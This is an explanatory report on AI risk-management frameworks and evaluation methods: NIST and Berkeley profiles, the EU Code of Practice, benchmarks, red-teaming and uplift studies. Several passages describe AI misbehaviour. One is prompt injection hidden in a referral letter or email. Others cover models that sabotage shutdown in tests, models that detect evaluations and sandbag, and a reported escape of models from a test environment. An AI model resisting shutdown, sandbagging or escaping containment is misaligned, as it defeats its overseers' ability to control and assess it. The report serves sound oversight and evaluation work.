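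| Main product of the action | Govern | Map | Measure | Manage | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A policy, plan, inventory, report or other document | 10 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 16 (30%) |
| A technical measure | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 (8%) |
| A test, assessment or measurement | 1 | 4 | 15 | 3 | 23 (43%) |
| Something else, such as training or consultation | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 10 (19%) |

If the whole profile has the same proportions as the sample, about 64 of its actions produce documents, 16 produce technical measures and 92 produce tests. If the sample can be treated as random, the shares for documents and tests could each be off by about 11 percentage points in either direction. Some classifications are also debatable. For example, MS-2.6-005 asks organisations to verify that a system can recover from errors. It is counted here as a test, although someone must first have built the recovery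 mechanism. Counting it and a similar action, on removing duplicate training data, as technical measures would raise the number of technical measures in the sample from four to six.

NIST's profile calls for more tests than documents, although documents dominate Govern, where 21 of the 58 actions begin with "Establish". The profile includes few technical measures and leaves most of the engineering to the organisation. For example, only one action is mainly about installing content filters, although others mention filtering.

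Many of the tests are also loose. Only eight of the 23 explicitly call for a quantitative measure, such as a rate, a statistic or a benchmark comparison. The others use words like "assess", "review" and "analyze", which a short written opinion could satisfy. None of the 212 actions sets a numerical limit, so an organisation could find a high error rate in its system and still have carried out the measurement that NIST suggested. MG-3.2-009 recommends retraining or retiring models that perform outside limits defined by the organisation itself.

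Six actions begin with "Consider". One of them, MP-5.1-003, is to consider whether to disclose the use of generative AI to users. A company that considers disclosure and decides against it has followed the suggestion.

### Berkeley's minimum for developers

The NIST profile has no minimum: it does not tell a developer which of the 212 actions to do first. Barrett and colleagues do set priorities. They describe nine steps as the "baseline or minimum expectations" for anyone who uses their profile:

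1. Check the other steps before each major decision to proceed with developing or deploying a model.
2. Take responsibility for the tasks that your organisation has the information or ability to do, particularly if others in the supply chain have much less.
3. Set limits on risk in advance.
4. Identify foreseeable uses, misuses and impacts.
5. Identify whether the model could cause severe or catastrophic harm.
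6. Have red teams, people who deliberately try to make a system fail, search for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses.
7. Track important risks even if nobody can measure them yet.
8. Apply controls throughout the model's life, such as independent audits and staged release.
9. Report the risk factors to customers, regulators and other affected people.

Two of these steps belong to subcategories for which NIST's profile has no actions: Map 1.5, on risk tolerance, and Manage 1.1, on whether to proceed. NIST addresses similar issues under Govern 1.3, but Barrett and colleagues make them hard to overlook because a developer must revisit all the steps at every major decision.

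The second step divides the work by who has the relevant knowledge. The developer would test whether the model helps with weapons, since few hospitals could run that test, and the hospital would test the summaries, since it has the patient records.

Some of the "minimum" guidance is weaker than that word suggests. Barrett and colleagues explain that "should" marks a recommendation and "can" marks a possibility, and the eighth step applies to controls "as appropriate". That phrase could give a developer who wants to avoid controls a lot of latitude.

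Barrett and colleagues are much more definite about publishing a model's weights, the adjustable numbers that make it work. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own computers, and the developer cannot shut those copies down. They therefore recommend that a developer first offer the model without releasing its weights and wait until it has gone long enough without substantial harm emerging. Even then, the developer should publish the weights only if it is confident enough about the remaining risks. They expect this confidence to be particularly hard to reach for the most capable models.

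The argument against such caution is that open weights let outsiders study and improve a model, including its safety. Barrett and colleagues accept this benefit, but argue that developers can achieve much of it through transparency and supervised access, or by opening smaller models. I find their order of steps persuasive because a developer that waits too long can still publish the weights, but one that publishes too early cannot take them back.

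Another control is incremental scale-up, in which a developer tests a model after each increase in size. If a dangerous ability develops gradually, testers may notice a weak form of it while it is still easy to respond. This would help less with an ability that appears suddenly between two tests.

### Extra controls for agents

Because agents can act, the Berkeley agentic profile focuses on what an agent is able and allowed to do. According to PPC Land, the profile defines six levels of autonomy, from L0, where a person has direct control, to L5, where the user only observes. At the top two levels, it calls for stronger oversight, including emergency shutdown, detailed activity logs and permissions that depend on an agent's role.

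The main limit on permissions is the principle of least privilege, an old rule in computer security that each program should have only the access its task requires. An agent that books hospital appointments needs access to the calendar but not to medical records. If it has no access to the records, an attacker who tricks it with instructions hidden in an email cannot make it leak them. This makes least privilege more robust than a control that depends on the model recognising the trick.

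The profile also recommends that a human give approval before an agent communicates with outsiders. It recommends three tiers of supervision, in which automated systems monitor routine actions, people review unusual or high-stakes ones, and a senior committee handles the most critical. Agents can carry identifiers that let investigators trace who did what. When an agent's reasoning is not transparent enough, the profile recommends treating the agent as untrusted and confining it to a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage. Shutdown can be automatic, for example when an agent exceeds its authorised scope, and can be partial, removing only some of the agent's abilities.

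Wiley Connect similarly advises companies, in more general terms, to look closely at how they define, limit and supervise an agent's authority, and to make its actions traceable.

*Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (Stanford Law School, 2026) calls the agentic profile the most comprehensive public framework of its kind but argues that its controls assume away the problem they are meant to solve. A checkpoint that triggers after a certain number of actions may come too late, because the agent may already have made the important decisions. Stopping one agent may not stop others to which it has delegated work. A shutdown mechanism is of limited use if the agent treats it as an obstacle, and according to the paper, the profile itself cites tests in which models sabotaged shutdown 79 times out of 100.

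The point about delegation seems right to me, since an organisation that stops only the first agent can leave that agent's helpers running with valid passwords. The complaint about late checkpoints goes too far, because the profile, in PPC Land's summary, recommends validating an agent's plans before it carries them out, as well as approval before external communication. The profile also tells organisations to prevent agents from circumventing shutdown, but does not explain how. Stanford Law School's critic, who promotes a rival catalogue of 48 controls, proposes more specific mechanisms, such as a dry run that compares an agent's intended actions with its approved ones. These controls are easier to build and test because they are specific, but that does not show that they work better.

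Even good controls can conflict. For example, one rule might let an agent email patients while another forbids it to send health data outside the hospital, which leaves it unclear whether the agent may email a patient their own test results. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) argues more generally that standards define what to control, but the running system still has to determine how the controls combine. Because a list of controls doesn't settle such cases, somebody has to do so before the agent encounters them.

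### Are the actions too general to audit?

Auditors need claims specific enough to be proved false. Under MS-2.6-006, organisations should verify that a system "properly" handles requests about cyberattacks and weapons. One auditor might accept a system that refuses 95% of such requests, and another might insist on 99.9%. Both could defend their reading, so readers learn very little from a report that the organisation "meets MS-2.6-006".

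The actions that call for documents are easier to audit. GV-1.3-007 recommends a plan for halting a dangerous system, and an auditor can ask to see the plan. But the plan's existence is weak evidence that anyone could halt the system in time. A company that wants a clean audit at low cost therefore has a perverse incentive to focus on producing documents.

NIST says it never intended the actions as audit criteria. They are voluntary, and NIST expects organisations to adapt them to the type of risk, the system, the stage of its life and the people involved. For example, a single permitted error rate would not suit both shoe advertisements and patient summaries. Specific advice also goes out of date quickly. Barrett and colleagues name particular benchmarks but tell readers to substitute newer ones when those become obsolete.

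This is a good defence of the profile as a guide, but a much weaker one of a company that cites the profile as proof of safety. The company chose which actions to follow and what would count as following them, so it may have set itself an easy test. As a partial remedy, Barrett and colleagues recommend documenting the options considered and the reasons for each choice, so that outsiders can at least challenge the reasons. Some industries also write more precise requirements of their own, as the US financial sector has done with 230 control objectives.

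The hospital could make GV-1.3-002 auditable by writing, "We will not launch if testers find more than one serious falsehood per 1,000 summaries, in a sample of at least 10,000." An auditor could then ask why the hospital chose that limit and check whether the hospital kept to it.

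## The evaluations that profiles prescribe, and the decision to deploy

The hospital's launch rule, no more than one serious falsehood per 1,000 summaries, is only as good as the test behind it. NIST recommends many kinds of test in its Measure actions, and they aren't interchangeable. A benchmark can show which of two models makes fewer errors, for example, but it can't show how many of those errors the nurses will catch. Most of the tests in the profiles belong to one of four kinds:

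| Kind of test | What goes in | What comes out | What it can support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark | A fixed set of questions or tasks and a marking rule | The share of items the model gets right | A comparison of models, or versions of one model, on similar items |
| Red-teaming | People or programs that try to cause a failure | A list of weaknesses, and sometimes the share of attacks that succeed | The claim that a weakness exists |
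| Uplift study | Two groups of people who do the same task, only one of which has the model | The difference between the groups' results | An estimate of how much the model helps people with that task |
| Field test | Real users in real or realistic conditions | The rate of errors, near misses or harm | An estimate of the risk in that setting |

The figures in the worked examples below, including the hospital's, are invented.

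### Benchmarks

To run a benchmark, testers give every item to the model under the same conditions, mark the answers by a fixed rule, usually by computer, and report the share that is correct. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, so a developer can run one after each change to a model. They are also useful to buyers, and MS-2.3-001 suggests considering benchmark scores when choosing a model to adapt. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark developed with CAISSI, a centre at NIST. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), DualChem should help government agencies determine the risk of using models in chemistry.

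NIST announced draft guidance on benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. No final version appears to have followed. The draft divides the work into three stages: defining the objective and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff and acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective.

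A hospital could easily get the first stage wrong by choosing a model because it did well on medical licensing questions. Those questions test medical knowledge, but the summariser's job is to stick to what the patient's record says. NIST warns in its profile that doing well in exams designed for humans doesn't guarantee that a system is valid or reliable in that field. This is a problem of construct validity, which means that a test measures what its users say it measures. MS-2.13-001 calls for evidence of construct validity for each metric used before deployment. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of construct validity in benchmarks, recommends defining the phenomenon first, then measuring only that, and analysing the errors as well as counting them.

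A benchmark can also measure the right thing on the wrong mix of cases. Suppose the summariser makes 0.5 serious errors per 1,000 summaries of short records and 4 per 1,000 summaries of long ones. The testers use 90% short records, because doctors can mark them quickly, but half the records on the wards are long:

Test: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.85 errors per 1,000

Wards: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.25 errors per 1,000

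The system meets the hospital's limit of one per 1,000 in the test but exceeds it in use, even though the counts are correct. A larger test with the same mix of short and long records would be just as misleading. The hospital could avoid this by reporting results for short and long records separately and weighting them by their share on the wards. MP-1.2-002 recommends checking that benchmarks represent the people who will use a system, but checking only the users would miss a problem with record length.

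Leaked test items are harder to deal with. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which can include public benchmarks and their answers. If a fifth of the items have leaked and the model has memorised them, a model that can really answer 60% will score

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%

and may overtake a better model that never had the answers. MS-2.11-001 suggests that organisations document possible contamination of this kind in their bias benchmarks. That is useful to readers, but it doesn't tell them how large the distortion is.

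NIST took a more direct approach in July 2026 with its AI Technology Evaluation. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that the programme uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. A model cannot have memorised unpublished items. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* notes that the first tests concern large vision language models, which process images as well as text, so the programme is not yet a general replacement for public benchmarks. But outsiders can't check hidden items for mistakes, and NIST notes that widely used test sets contain wrong labels.

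### How much a score can prove

Suppose the hospital's testers check 10,000 summaries and find eight serious falsehoods. The observed rate is 0.8 per 1,000, which is under the limit. But another 10,000 summaries might contain five, or thirteen. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the observed failure rate and n the number of tests. It gives a range of about 0.25 to 1.35 per 1,000. The approximation is poor when there are so few failures, and an exact calculation gives about 0.35 to 1.6 per 1,000. The result is therefore compatible with a true rate well above the hospital's limit.

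This exposes a gap in the launch rule, which is based on what testers find rather than on the true rate. A system with a true rate of 1.2 per 1,000 would still pass about one time in three by luck. The hospital could instead require the upper end of the exact interval to be below one per 1,000, which allows at most three falsehoods in a sample of 10,000. However, a system with an acceptable true rate of 0.8 per 1,000 would then pass only about 4% of the time. With 100,000 summaries, it would pass about half the time, but doctors would have to mark ten times as many. Any threshold involves a trade-off between launching bad systems and rejecting good ones.

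A perfect result is also less reassuring than it looks. If a system fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

which statisticians call the rule of three. No failures in 300 tests are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a failure rate of 1%. Over a million uses, that would be 10,000 failures. To support a claim of less than one failure in a million uses, the testers would need about three million tests without a single failure. This is why a short test can be good evidence about common errors and almost worthless for rare disasters.

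It matters a lot that the tests are independent. Suppose the 300 tests are 30 rewordings of each of ten requests, and the system handles all the versions of a request in the same way. The testers have then effectively run only ten tests, and the failure rate could be as high as 26%. This mistake is easy to make with automated test sets, because a model can generate thousands of near-copies at almost no cost.

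Repeating the same questions has a similar limit. Models can give different answers to the same question, so testers often ask it several times and take the average. This reduces the uncertainty from the model's randomness but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. For a benchmark with n questions and r attempts at each, the standard error, a measure of how far the average score is likely to be from the model's true average on similar questions, is

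√((b + w/r)/n)

where b is the variance between questions and w the variance between attempts at one question. Take 200 questions, an average score of 70%, and b and w both equal to 0.105. One attempt per question gives a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. Ten attempts cost ten times as much and reduce it only to 2.4 points. New questions would usually be a better use of the money.

NIST's statistical report, NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's performance on a particular benchmark from its "generalized accuracy". It uses generalised linear mixed models, which estimate how hard each question is and separate the sources of variation. NIST applied the method to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks and found that in many cases it quantified uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The method can't correct for a benchmark that measures the wrong thing, so the hospital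 could have a very precise estimate of the summariser's performance on licensing questions and still know little about its summaries.

### Red-teaming

The organisers of a red-teaming exercise first decide what counts as a failure, such as revealing a patient's name to the wrong person. They then recruit a team, give it access and instructions, record what it tries, and pass the successful attacks to the people who can fix the system. Under MS-2.8-002, they also document the instructions, since a team not told to look for privacy leaks may well find none.

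The results of red-teaming depend on the team as well as the system. NIST describes four kinds of team: members of the public, experts, a combination of the two, and people working with generative AI. Members of the public may use a system in ways its designers did not anticipate, and this works better with large groups. Experts can recognise a dangerous answer that would look harmless to a layperson. Teams that use generative AI can cost less than human testers alone and may find different kinds of harm. NIST also recommends that the people who run these exercises not be directly involved in developing the model (MS-1.3-003).

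For the hospital, an expert team might hide instructions in a referral letter and see whether the summariser follows them. One success proves that the weakness exists, but it doesn't show how common the problem will be, because the testers chose the letter to cause trouble and real letters rarely contain hidden instructions. If the team succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts, the hospital shouldn't report that the summariser has a 30% failure rate in normal use.

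A failed attack does not prove that a model is safe. Red-teamers drop approaches that don't work and spend more time on promising ones, so their attempts aren't a random sample and the rule of three doesn't apply. A report that "experts found no serious weakness" means little without details of who the experts were, how long they worked and what access they had. Tests of safeguards have the same problem, so the EU Code calls for testing safeguards under adversarial pressure.

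There is less official guidance on red-teaming than on benchmarks. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, leaves out adversarial tests of safeguards, even though testers can automate some of them. It also leaves out evaluations of agents, which raise further questions about the tools and the isolated environment that testers give the agent. For those, it refers readers to other documents, including NIST's unfinished AI 800-2.

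### Uplift studies

An uplift study measures what people can do with a model that they could not do without it. Such studies are especially relevant to weapons. A model might score highly on a biology benchmark and still add little to what a search engine offers, while a model with a mediocre score might be very good at helping a beginner past the step that always goes wrong.

The basic design resembles a drug trial. Researchers recruit people with a specified level of skill and assign them at random to two groups. Both groups get the same task, the same time and access to the internet, but only one gets the model. Graders who don't know which group a person was in mark the results. The uplift is

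U = s₁ − s₀

where s₁ is the success rate with the model and s₀ the success rate without it. Random assignment is what makes the design convincing, because otherwise the more skilled participants might choose to use the model, and their skill would look like uplift.

If 30 of 100 people succeed with the model and 20 of 100 without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points. The 95% interval is

0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/100 + 0.2 × 0.8/100)

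or about −2 to 22 points. The same study is compatible with a model that makes no difference and with one that doubles the success rate. A developer could truthfully report "no statistically significant uplift", and many readers would wrongly conclude that the model is harmless. With 1,000 people in each group the interval shrinks to about 6 to 14 points, but few laboratories could supervise 2,000 people doing a realistic biology task. Small studies of dangerous tasks can therefore rule out only very large effects.

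If the control group's search engine now includes answers from a language model, the study measures the advantage of one model over another. That may be the right comparison for deciding whether to release one more model, since people already have the older one. But small improvements across a series of models can add up to a large change that no single study detects.

Researchers also can't ask volunteers to build a real weapon. Instead, they use a harmless task with similar steps, or a written plan that experts grade, and then have to argue that success on the substitute predicts success on the real task. The substitute can overestimate the risk, because a volunteer who writes a good plan may have no laboratory skills. It can also underestimate the risk, because a determined attacker may keep trying for months, while a volunteer stops after a day.

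NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the first public draft of its guidance on uplift studies, NIST SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026, with comments open until 22 February 2027. Until NIST finishes it, a company that reports an uplift study in the United States has no final NIST guidance specifically on the method. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) names human uplift studies as one possible method but does not require them. Such studies fit the code's definition of weapons risk well, because it includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors.

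### Field tests

Field tests examine the system together with the people who use it. NIST describes them as structured tests that simulate deployment conditions and show how people interpret and act on AI-generated information. With large groups of users, they can estimate how likely a harm is in practice.

The hospital needs a field test to measure how well its nurses catch false summaries. It could put 50 summaries with known falsehoods into a ward's normal workload, count how many the nurses correct, and remove the rest before a doctor relies on them. If the nurses catch 40, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 67% to 89%. If the other figures are unchanged, the hospital's residual risk, estimated at 1.2 wrong treatments a year, could then be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2. Testing the nurses with 50 more false summaries might narrow that range more than adding thousands of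 benchmark questions.

Nurses who know about a field test may check more carefully than usual, which distorts the results. They may also become less careful after a year in which the summariser is nearly always right, and a test that is too short will miss that change. Testers also can't ethically expose patients to a serious risk just to measure it. NIST recommends following the rules for research on human subjects, including informed consent.

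The results of a field test also apply only to the system tested. The same model may do better or worse with different instructions, or on a ward with different staff. NIST's ARIA programme takes account of differences in instructions by testing applications built on generative AI, to which their makers give it access (NIST, 2025). Field testing is still immature. After three workshops and a literature review, NIST (2026) reported repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring deployed systems, including through field studies.

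This is a serious gap, because NIST says in its profile that current methods of testing before deployment may be inadequate, unsystematic or a poor match for real use. Laboratory results are hard to generalise because small changes in wording can alter a model's answers and people use the same model for very different things. Harm to society or harm over many years is even harder to estimate. NIST still recommends using the available tests until better ones exist, which is reasonable as long as the people who approve a launch know about these limits.

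### Drawing out a model's full ability

When a model fails a test of dangerous ability, either it lacks the ability or the testers didn't manage to draw it out. Evaluators call their efforts to draw it out "elicitation". They may rewrite the instructions, provide tools, allow more computing time, or fine-tune the model so that it stops refusing. The hospital tests its summariser to learn how it normally behaves, while a developer that tests for weapons risk wants to know the most that an attacker could get out of the model.

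The number of attempts alone can change the result greatly. If a model solves a task in one attempt out of five, its chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts is

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67

Evaluators call this measure pass@5. Both figures are correct, but 67% is more relevant if an attacker can try five times and recognise a successful answer, and 20% is more relevant if the first mistake ruins the attempt.

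Under the European Commission's Code, signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation in their full assessments. The elicitation must match the abilities of the attackers in their own risk scenarios, and the tools and software that people will probably combine with the model. Matching the tools is particularly important for agents, because a developer that tests a model only as a chatbot, then sells it with access to a code editor and a web browser, has tested a less capable product than the one it sells.

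*Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compares what developers disclosed about eight models with this part of the Code. It records practices such as flexible limits on output length in hacking tests and pass@5 results in tests of weapons-related abilities. Such details let readers judge how hard the developer tried to elicit the model's abilities. Without them, a low score could simply reflect too little effort in testing.

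An evaluation may also fail because the model recognises that it is being tested, since it could then behave better than usual or deliberately do badly. Suppose a model helps with 5% of dangerous requests in ordinary use but with none when it recognises a test, and it recognises four tests in five. The testers will measure a rate of 1%. Running more tests will make that figure more precise but won't bring it closer to 5%.

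In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to PYMNTS. The incident shows that testers can't assume a model will stay within the test they set, though it isn't evidence that the models hid their abilities. PYMNTS reports that it strengthened calls for test environments that are closer to real conditions and give models fewer chances to manipulate or memorise the test data.

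The Code requires signatories to minimise the risk of deception during tests, including sandbagging. Fine-tuning can help, since supervised practice at a task may make it harder for a model to feign incompetence. Testers can also make a test resemble normal use, or read the model's intermediate reasoning for signs that it has noticed the test. None of these methods can prove that a model has shown everything it can do, and the Code mentions that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour harder to identify later.

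### External evaluators

A developer that tests its own model has an interest in a good result, so the European Commission's Code also requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test for each systemic risk. A signatory is exempt if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed. It is also exempt if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

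Under the Code, evaluators should have adequate access to the model, which may include its internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards. It gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods, including time to design the tests and fix faults in them. Developers must not analyse the evaluators' questions or the model's answers without permission, because doing so might let them train the model for the test.

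After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, again with an exception for similarly safe models. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Without these protections, an evaluator who depends on the company's goodwill for future access might soften a critical report. CSET called the chapter the "clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects leading developers to test and secure their models.

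To qualify for the exception for similar models, a new model must score no higher than the older one on every relevant lightweight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error, and the developer must have no other reason to expect more risk. If there were no margin and two equally capable models took ten independent benchmarks, the new one would score no higher on all ten only about once in 1,000 times. The exception's strictness therefore depends on what a developer counts as negligible. The Code lets developers disregard small increases in ability that don't materially raise the risk, which is sensible but leaves room for disagreement about which increases are small enough.

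### From a result to a decision

Deciding whether a system should launch takes both an evaluation and a judgement about how much harm is tolerable. In the AI RMF, an organisation determines its risk tolerance (Map 1.5), tests the system, and then decides whether development or deployment should proceed (Manage 1.1). The minimum thresholds in GV-1.3-002 connect the risk tolerance to that final decision.

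The hospital can derive its threshold from its tolerance. Suppose its board accepts at most T wrong treatments a year from false summaries. The highest acceptable rate of falsehoods is

r = T / (N × (1 − c) × h)

where N is the number of summaries a year, c the share of falsehoods that nurses catch, and h the share of the remaining ones that lead to a wrong treatment. With T = 1.2, N = 120,000, c = 0.8 and h = 1/20, r is 0.001, or one per 1,000. This is where a limit like the hospital's could come from. If the nurses catch only 67%, the low end of the field test's range, the limit has to fall to about 0.6 per 1,000. Writing the calculation down has the advantage that a doctor who disagrees with the result can see which number to dispute.

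NIST recommends sharing the results with whoever has authority to approve a release (MS-2.3-003) and documenting the trade-offs for risks that stay within the organisation's tolerance (MG-1.3-001). It doesn't say what to do if the confidence interval includes the threshold, and neither does NAAIMES, whose guidance excludes the interpretation of results. The hospital should settle this before the test, because afterwards the staff who want to launch will be tempted to call eight falsehoods a pass. It could, for example, treat an unclear result as a "no" until it has tested more summaries.

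### The European acceptance criteria

The European Commission's Code has a more demanding procedure for the most advanced models. For each systemic risk, the developer writes scenarios of how harm could happen, evaluates the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The developer then compares the model with the risk tiers in its own safety framework. The tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. Developers may use other criteria for some risks, but not for the four that the Code specifies.

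The comparison must include a safety margin. For example, a tier might begin at 60% on a test of weapons knowledge. A model scores 54%, with a statistical uncertainty of 4 points, and better elicitation raised earlier models' scores by about 5 points after release. These add up to about 63%, so a cautious developer would treat the model as having reached the tier. The Code requires the margin to account for possible underestimates like this one, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that might fail, but it doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

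A developer may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it must take measures such as adding safeguards or restricting or withdrawing the model, and then repeat the assessment. Its report to the EU's AI Office must justify the decision in detail and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report must also include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are too few to establish a failure rate, but they can reveal a badly designed test, such as one where the model refused every question and the developer counted the refusals as a lack of knowledge.

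The Code also requires a developer to forecast, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, along with its assumptions. Forecasts are useful because some safeguards take longer to build than a model takes to train. A developer that expects to reach the next tier within six months but needs a year to secure its computers already has a problem, even if its current model passes every test. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a sample framework for the Code that includes a section for these timelines.

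AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* presents the tiers as an advance commitment, because companies must decide which capabilities would be unacceptable before they are under pressure to release a model. This is an advantage, but the commitment is limited because developers choose their own tiers and can revise their frameworks, as long as they record what changed and why. The AI Office could use that record to notice that a company raised a threshold shortly before its model would have crossed it, but the record alone would not prevent this.

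AI Frontiers also criticises the usual practice of estimating a model's capabilities but not its actual risk. The same capability is more dangerous in a model that anyone can download than in one that only a few vetted laboratories can use. The Code addresses this by requiring estimates of both probability and severity, but it accepts a verbal rating such as "moderate", which two developers could apply to very different levels of risk. Numbers would be easier to compare, but they may suggest more precision than anyone has about events that have never happened.

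### Developers' own thresholds

Several developers had written capability thresholds before the Code took effect. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) assesses eight companies against the Code's rule on acceptance criteria. It lists frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dated April to September 2025, but none from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Companies revise these documents often, so anyone relying on a threshold needs to know which version was in force when the developer made its decision.

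OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets two such thresholds. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could create unprecedented ones. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The company therefore doesn't usually abandon a model that crosses a threshold, but the case for release then depends on the safeguards, and the most important tests are those that check whether the safeguards work.

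The hospital's limit is different because a summariser that exceeds it doesn't launch. When a developer's rule only requires stronger protection for a model that has "crossed a danger threshold", releasing the model with that protection doesn't break the rule, though people who read the phrase may assume it does. A model just below the threshold may also be less safe than readers assume, because the developer may have misjudged its ability or set the threshold too high.

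The decision to deploy depends heavily on whether a company requires evidence that a model is safe before relaxing protections, or evidence that it is dangerous before adding them. Anthropic took precautions with Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out a dangerous ability, and under such a rule an inconclusive test leads to more protection. If a company instead waits for proof of danger, the same test leads to less protection, and a small or careless study can even work in the company's favour. For rare and severe harms, where the statistics are almost always inconclusive, this choice may affect the decision more than the exact threshold does.

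A decision to deploy also needs to be revisited over time. MS-2.5-006 recommends regularly reviewing a system's guardrails and the original reasons for considering it safe, particularly if people start to use it in new circumstances. If the hospital's supplier replaces the underlying model, the 10,000 summaries that justified the launch no longer show how the system performs, and the hospital needs to test the new one.

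## Templates filled in for a single model

When a supplier replaces the model behind the hospital's summariser, the hospital has to find out what the new model is before it can plan a test. Several groups have designed forms that describe one model or system in a fixed set of fields. The forms differ in who may read them and whether they contain test results.

### The Credo AI proposal

In 2019 Mitchell and colleagues introduced the model card, a short document that describes a model's intended uses, technical details and ethical considerations, mainly for technical readers. In 2023 Derczynski and colleagues proposed risk cards. Each card describes a single risk, lists the people it could harm and gives sample prompts that trigger it, so that testers can reuse the card on many models.

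Sherman and Eisenberg argued in *AI Risk Profiles* (2023) that model cards don't treat risk in a standard way and are less useful for multi-purpose systems, where unintended uses are often the main worry. They worked at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and wrote for corporate buyers and regulators. Their "risk profile" is a template completed for one system, unlike NIST's profiles.

Sherman and Eisenberg's template covers nine categories of risk: abuse and misuse, compliance, environmental and societal impact, explainability and transparency, fairness and bias, long-term and existential risk, performance and robustness, privacy, and security. NIST's list of twelve risks has no heading for compliance or explainability, and it excludes speculative risks, which the template includes.

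A completed profile has four main parts:

- **Introduction:** what the system does, its inputs and outputs, its intended uses, and the developer's reputation and investors.
- **Risks and mitigations:** a summary table, followed by scenarios of how each kind of harm could happen and what the developer does about it.
- **Evaluations:** mostly the developer's own published benchmark results, with outside rankings where they exist.
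- **Compliance:** whether the system conforms to eight laws and standards, including the EU's data protection regulation.

To fill in the second part, the writer thinks of bad outcomes from any use of the system and keeps those that seem likely or serious enough. The evidence comes from academic papers, marketing material, independent tests and tests of similar systems. Sherman and Eisenberg did this for Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT APIs, Microsoft Copilot, GitHub Copilot and Midjourney, using only public information and without help from the developers.

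Each completed template was a report of several pages with a yes/no table at the front. GitHub Copilot's table, for example, shows which of the nine risks apply to the product and which of them GitHub has built mitigations for. A buyer can read the table in a minute, but it leaves out most of what the buyer needs. It doesn't show how well a mitigation works, so a filter that stops 99% of harmful requests gets the same "yes" as one that stops 20%.

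Sherman and Eisenberg acknowledged that the table also gives every risk the same weight. A remote possibility, such as a model learning to acquire resources, takes up as much room as racial stereotypes in hiring decisions, which are much more likely. They considered numerical scores, but without data on actual harm the scores would mostly reflect the writer's opinions. They also warned readers not to confuse reducing a risk with eliminating it. They did not test whether buyers who read the profiles made better choices.

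Who fills in the template also affects the result. An outsider has less reason to hide embarrassing facts, but the developer knows about tests it never published. The developer fills in the EU's forms, so they benefit from inside knowledge, but their main weakness is the developer's interest in looking good.

### The EU's Model Documentation Form

The transparency chapter of the EU's Code of Practice covers general-purpose models of all kinds. Its template is the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, in which crosses beside each field show which of three groups may read the answer: the AI Office (the Commission body that supervises these models), national authorities, and "downstream providers" (companies that build the model into their own systems).

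| Part of the form | Authorities | Downstream providers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | Developer, model name, release dates, any earlier model it is built on, proof of authenticity | The same, without the proof of authenticity |
| Design | Architecture, main design choices, types of input and output, number of parameters | Architecture, types of input and output, a range for the number of parameters |
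| Distribution | Channels, level of access, link to the licence | Channels open to them, type of licence |
| Use | Acceptable-use policy, intended or prohibited uses, suitable kinds of system | The same, plus the hardware, software and other means they need for integration |
| Training | Main steps, methods and the reasons for them | Nothing |
| Data | Type, origin, selection, amount, characteristics, cleaning, checks for illegal material and bias | Type, origin and cleaning |
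| Computing and energy | Training time, number of operations, energy, computing needed to run the model | Nothing |

Developers should give downstream providers their part of the template without waiting for a request. The AI Office has to request its part and state a legal basis and purpose, and national authorities have to go through the AI Office. The AI Office can also get more detail than national authorities. For example, it can learn that a developer used 2.4 × 10^25 operations to train a model, while a national authority gets only the order of magnitude.

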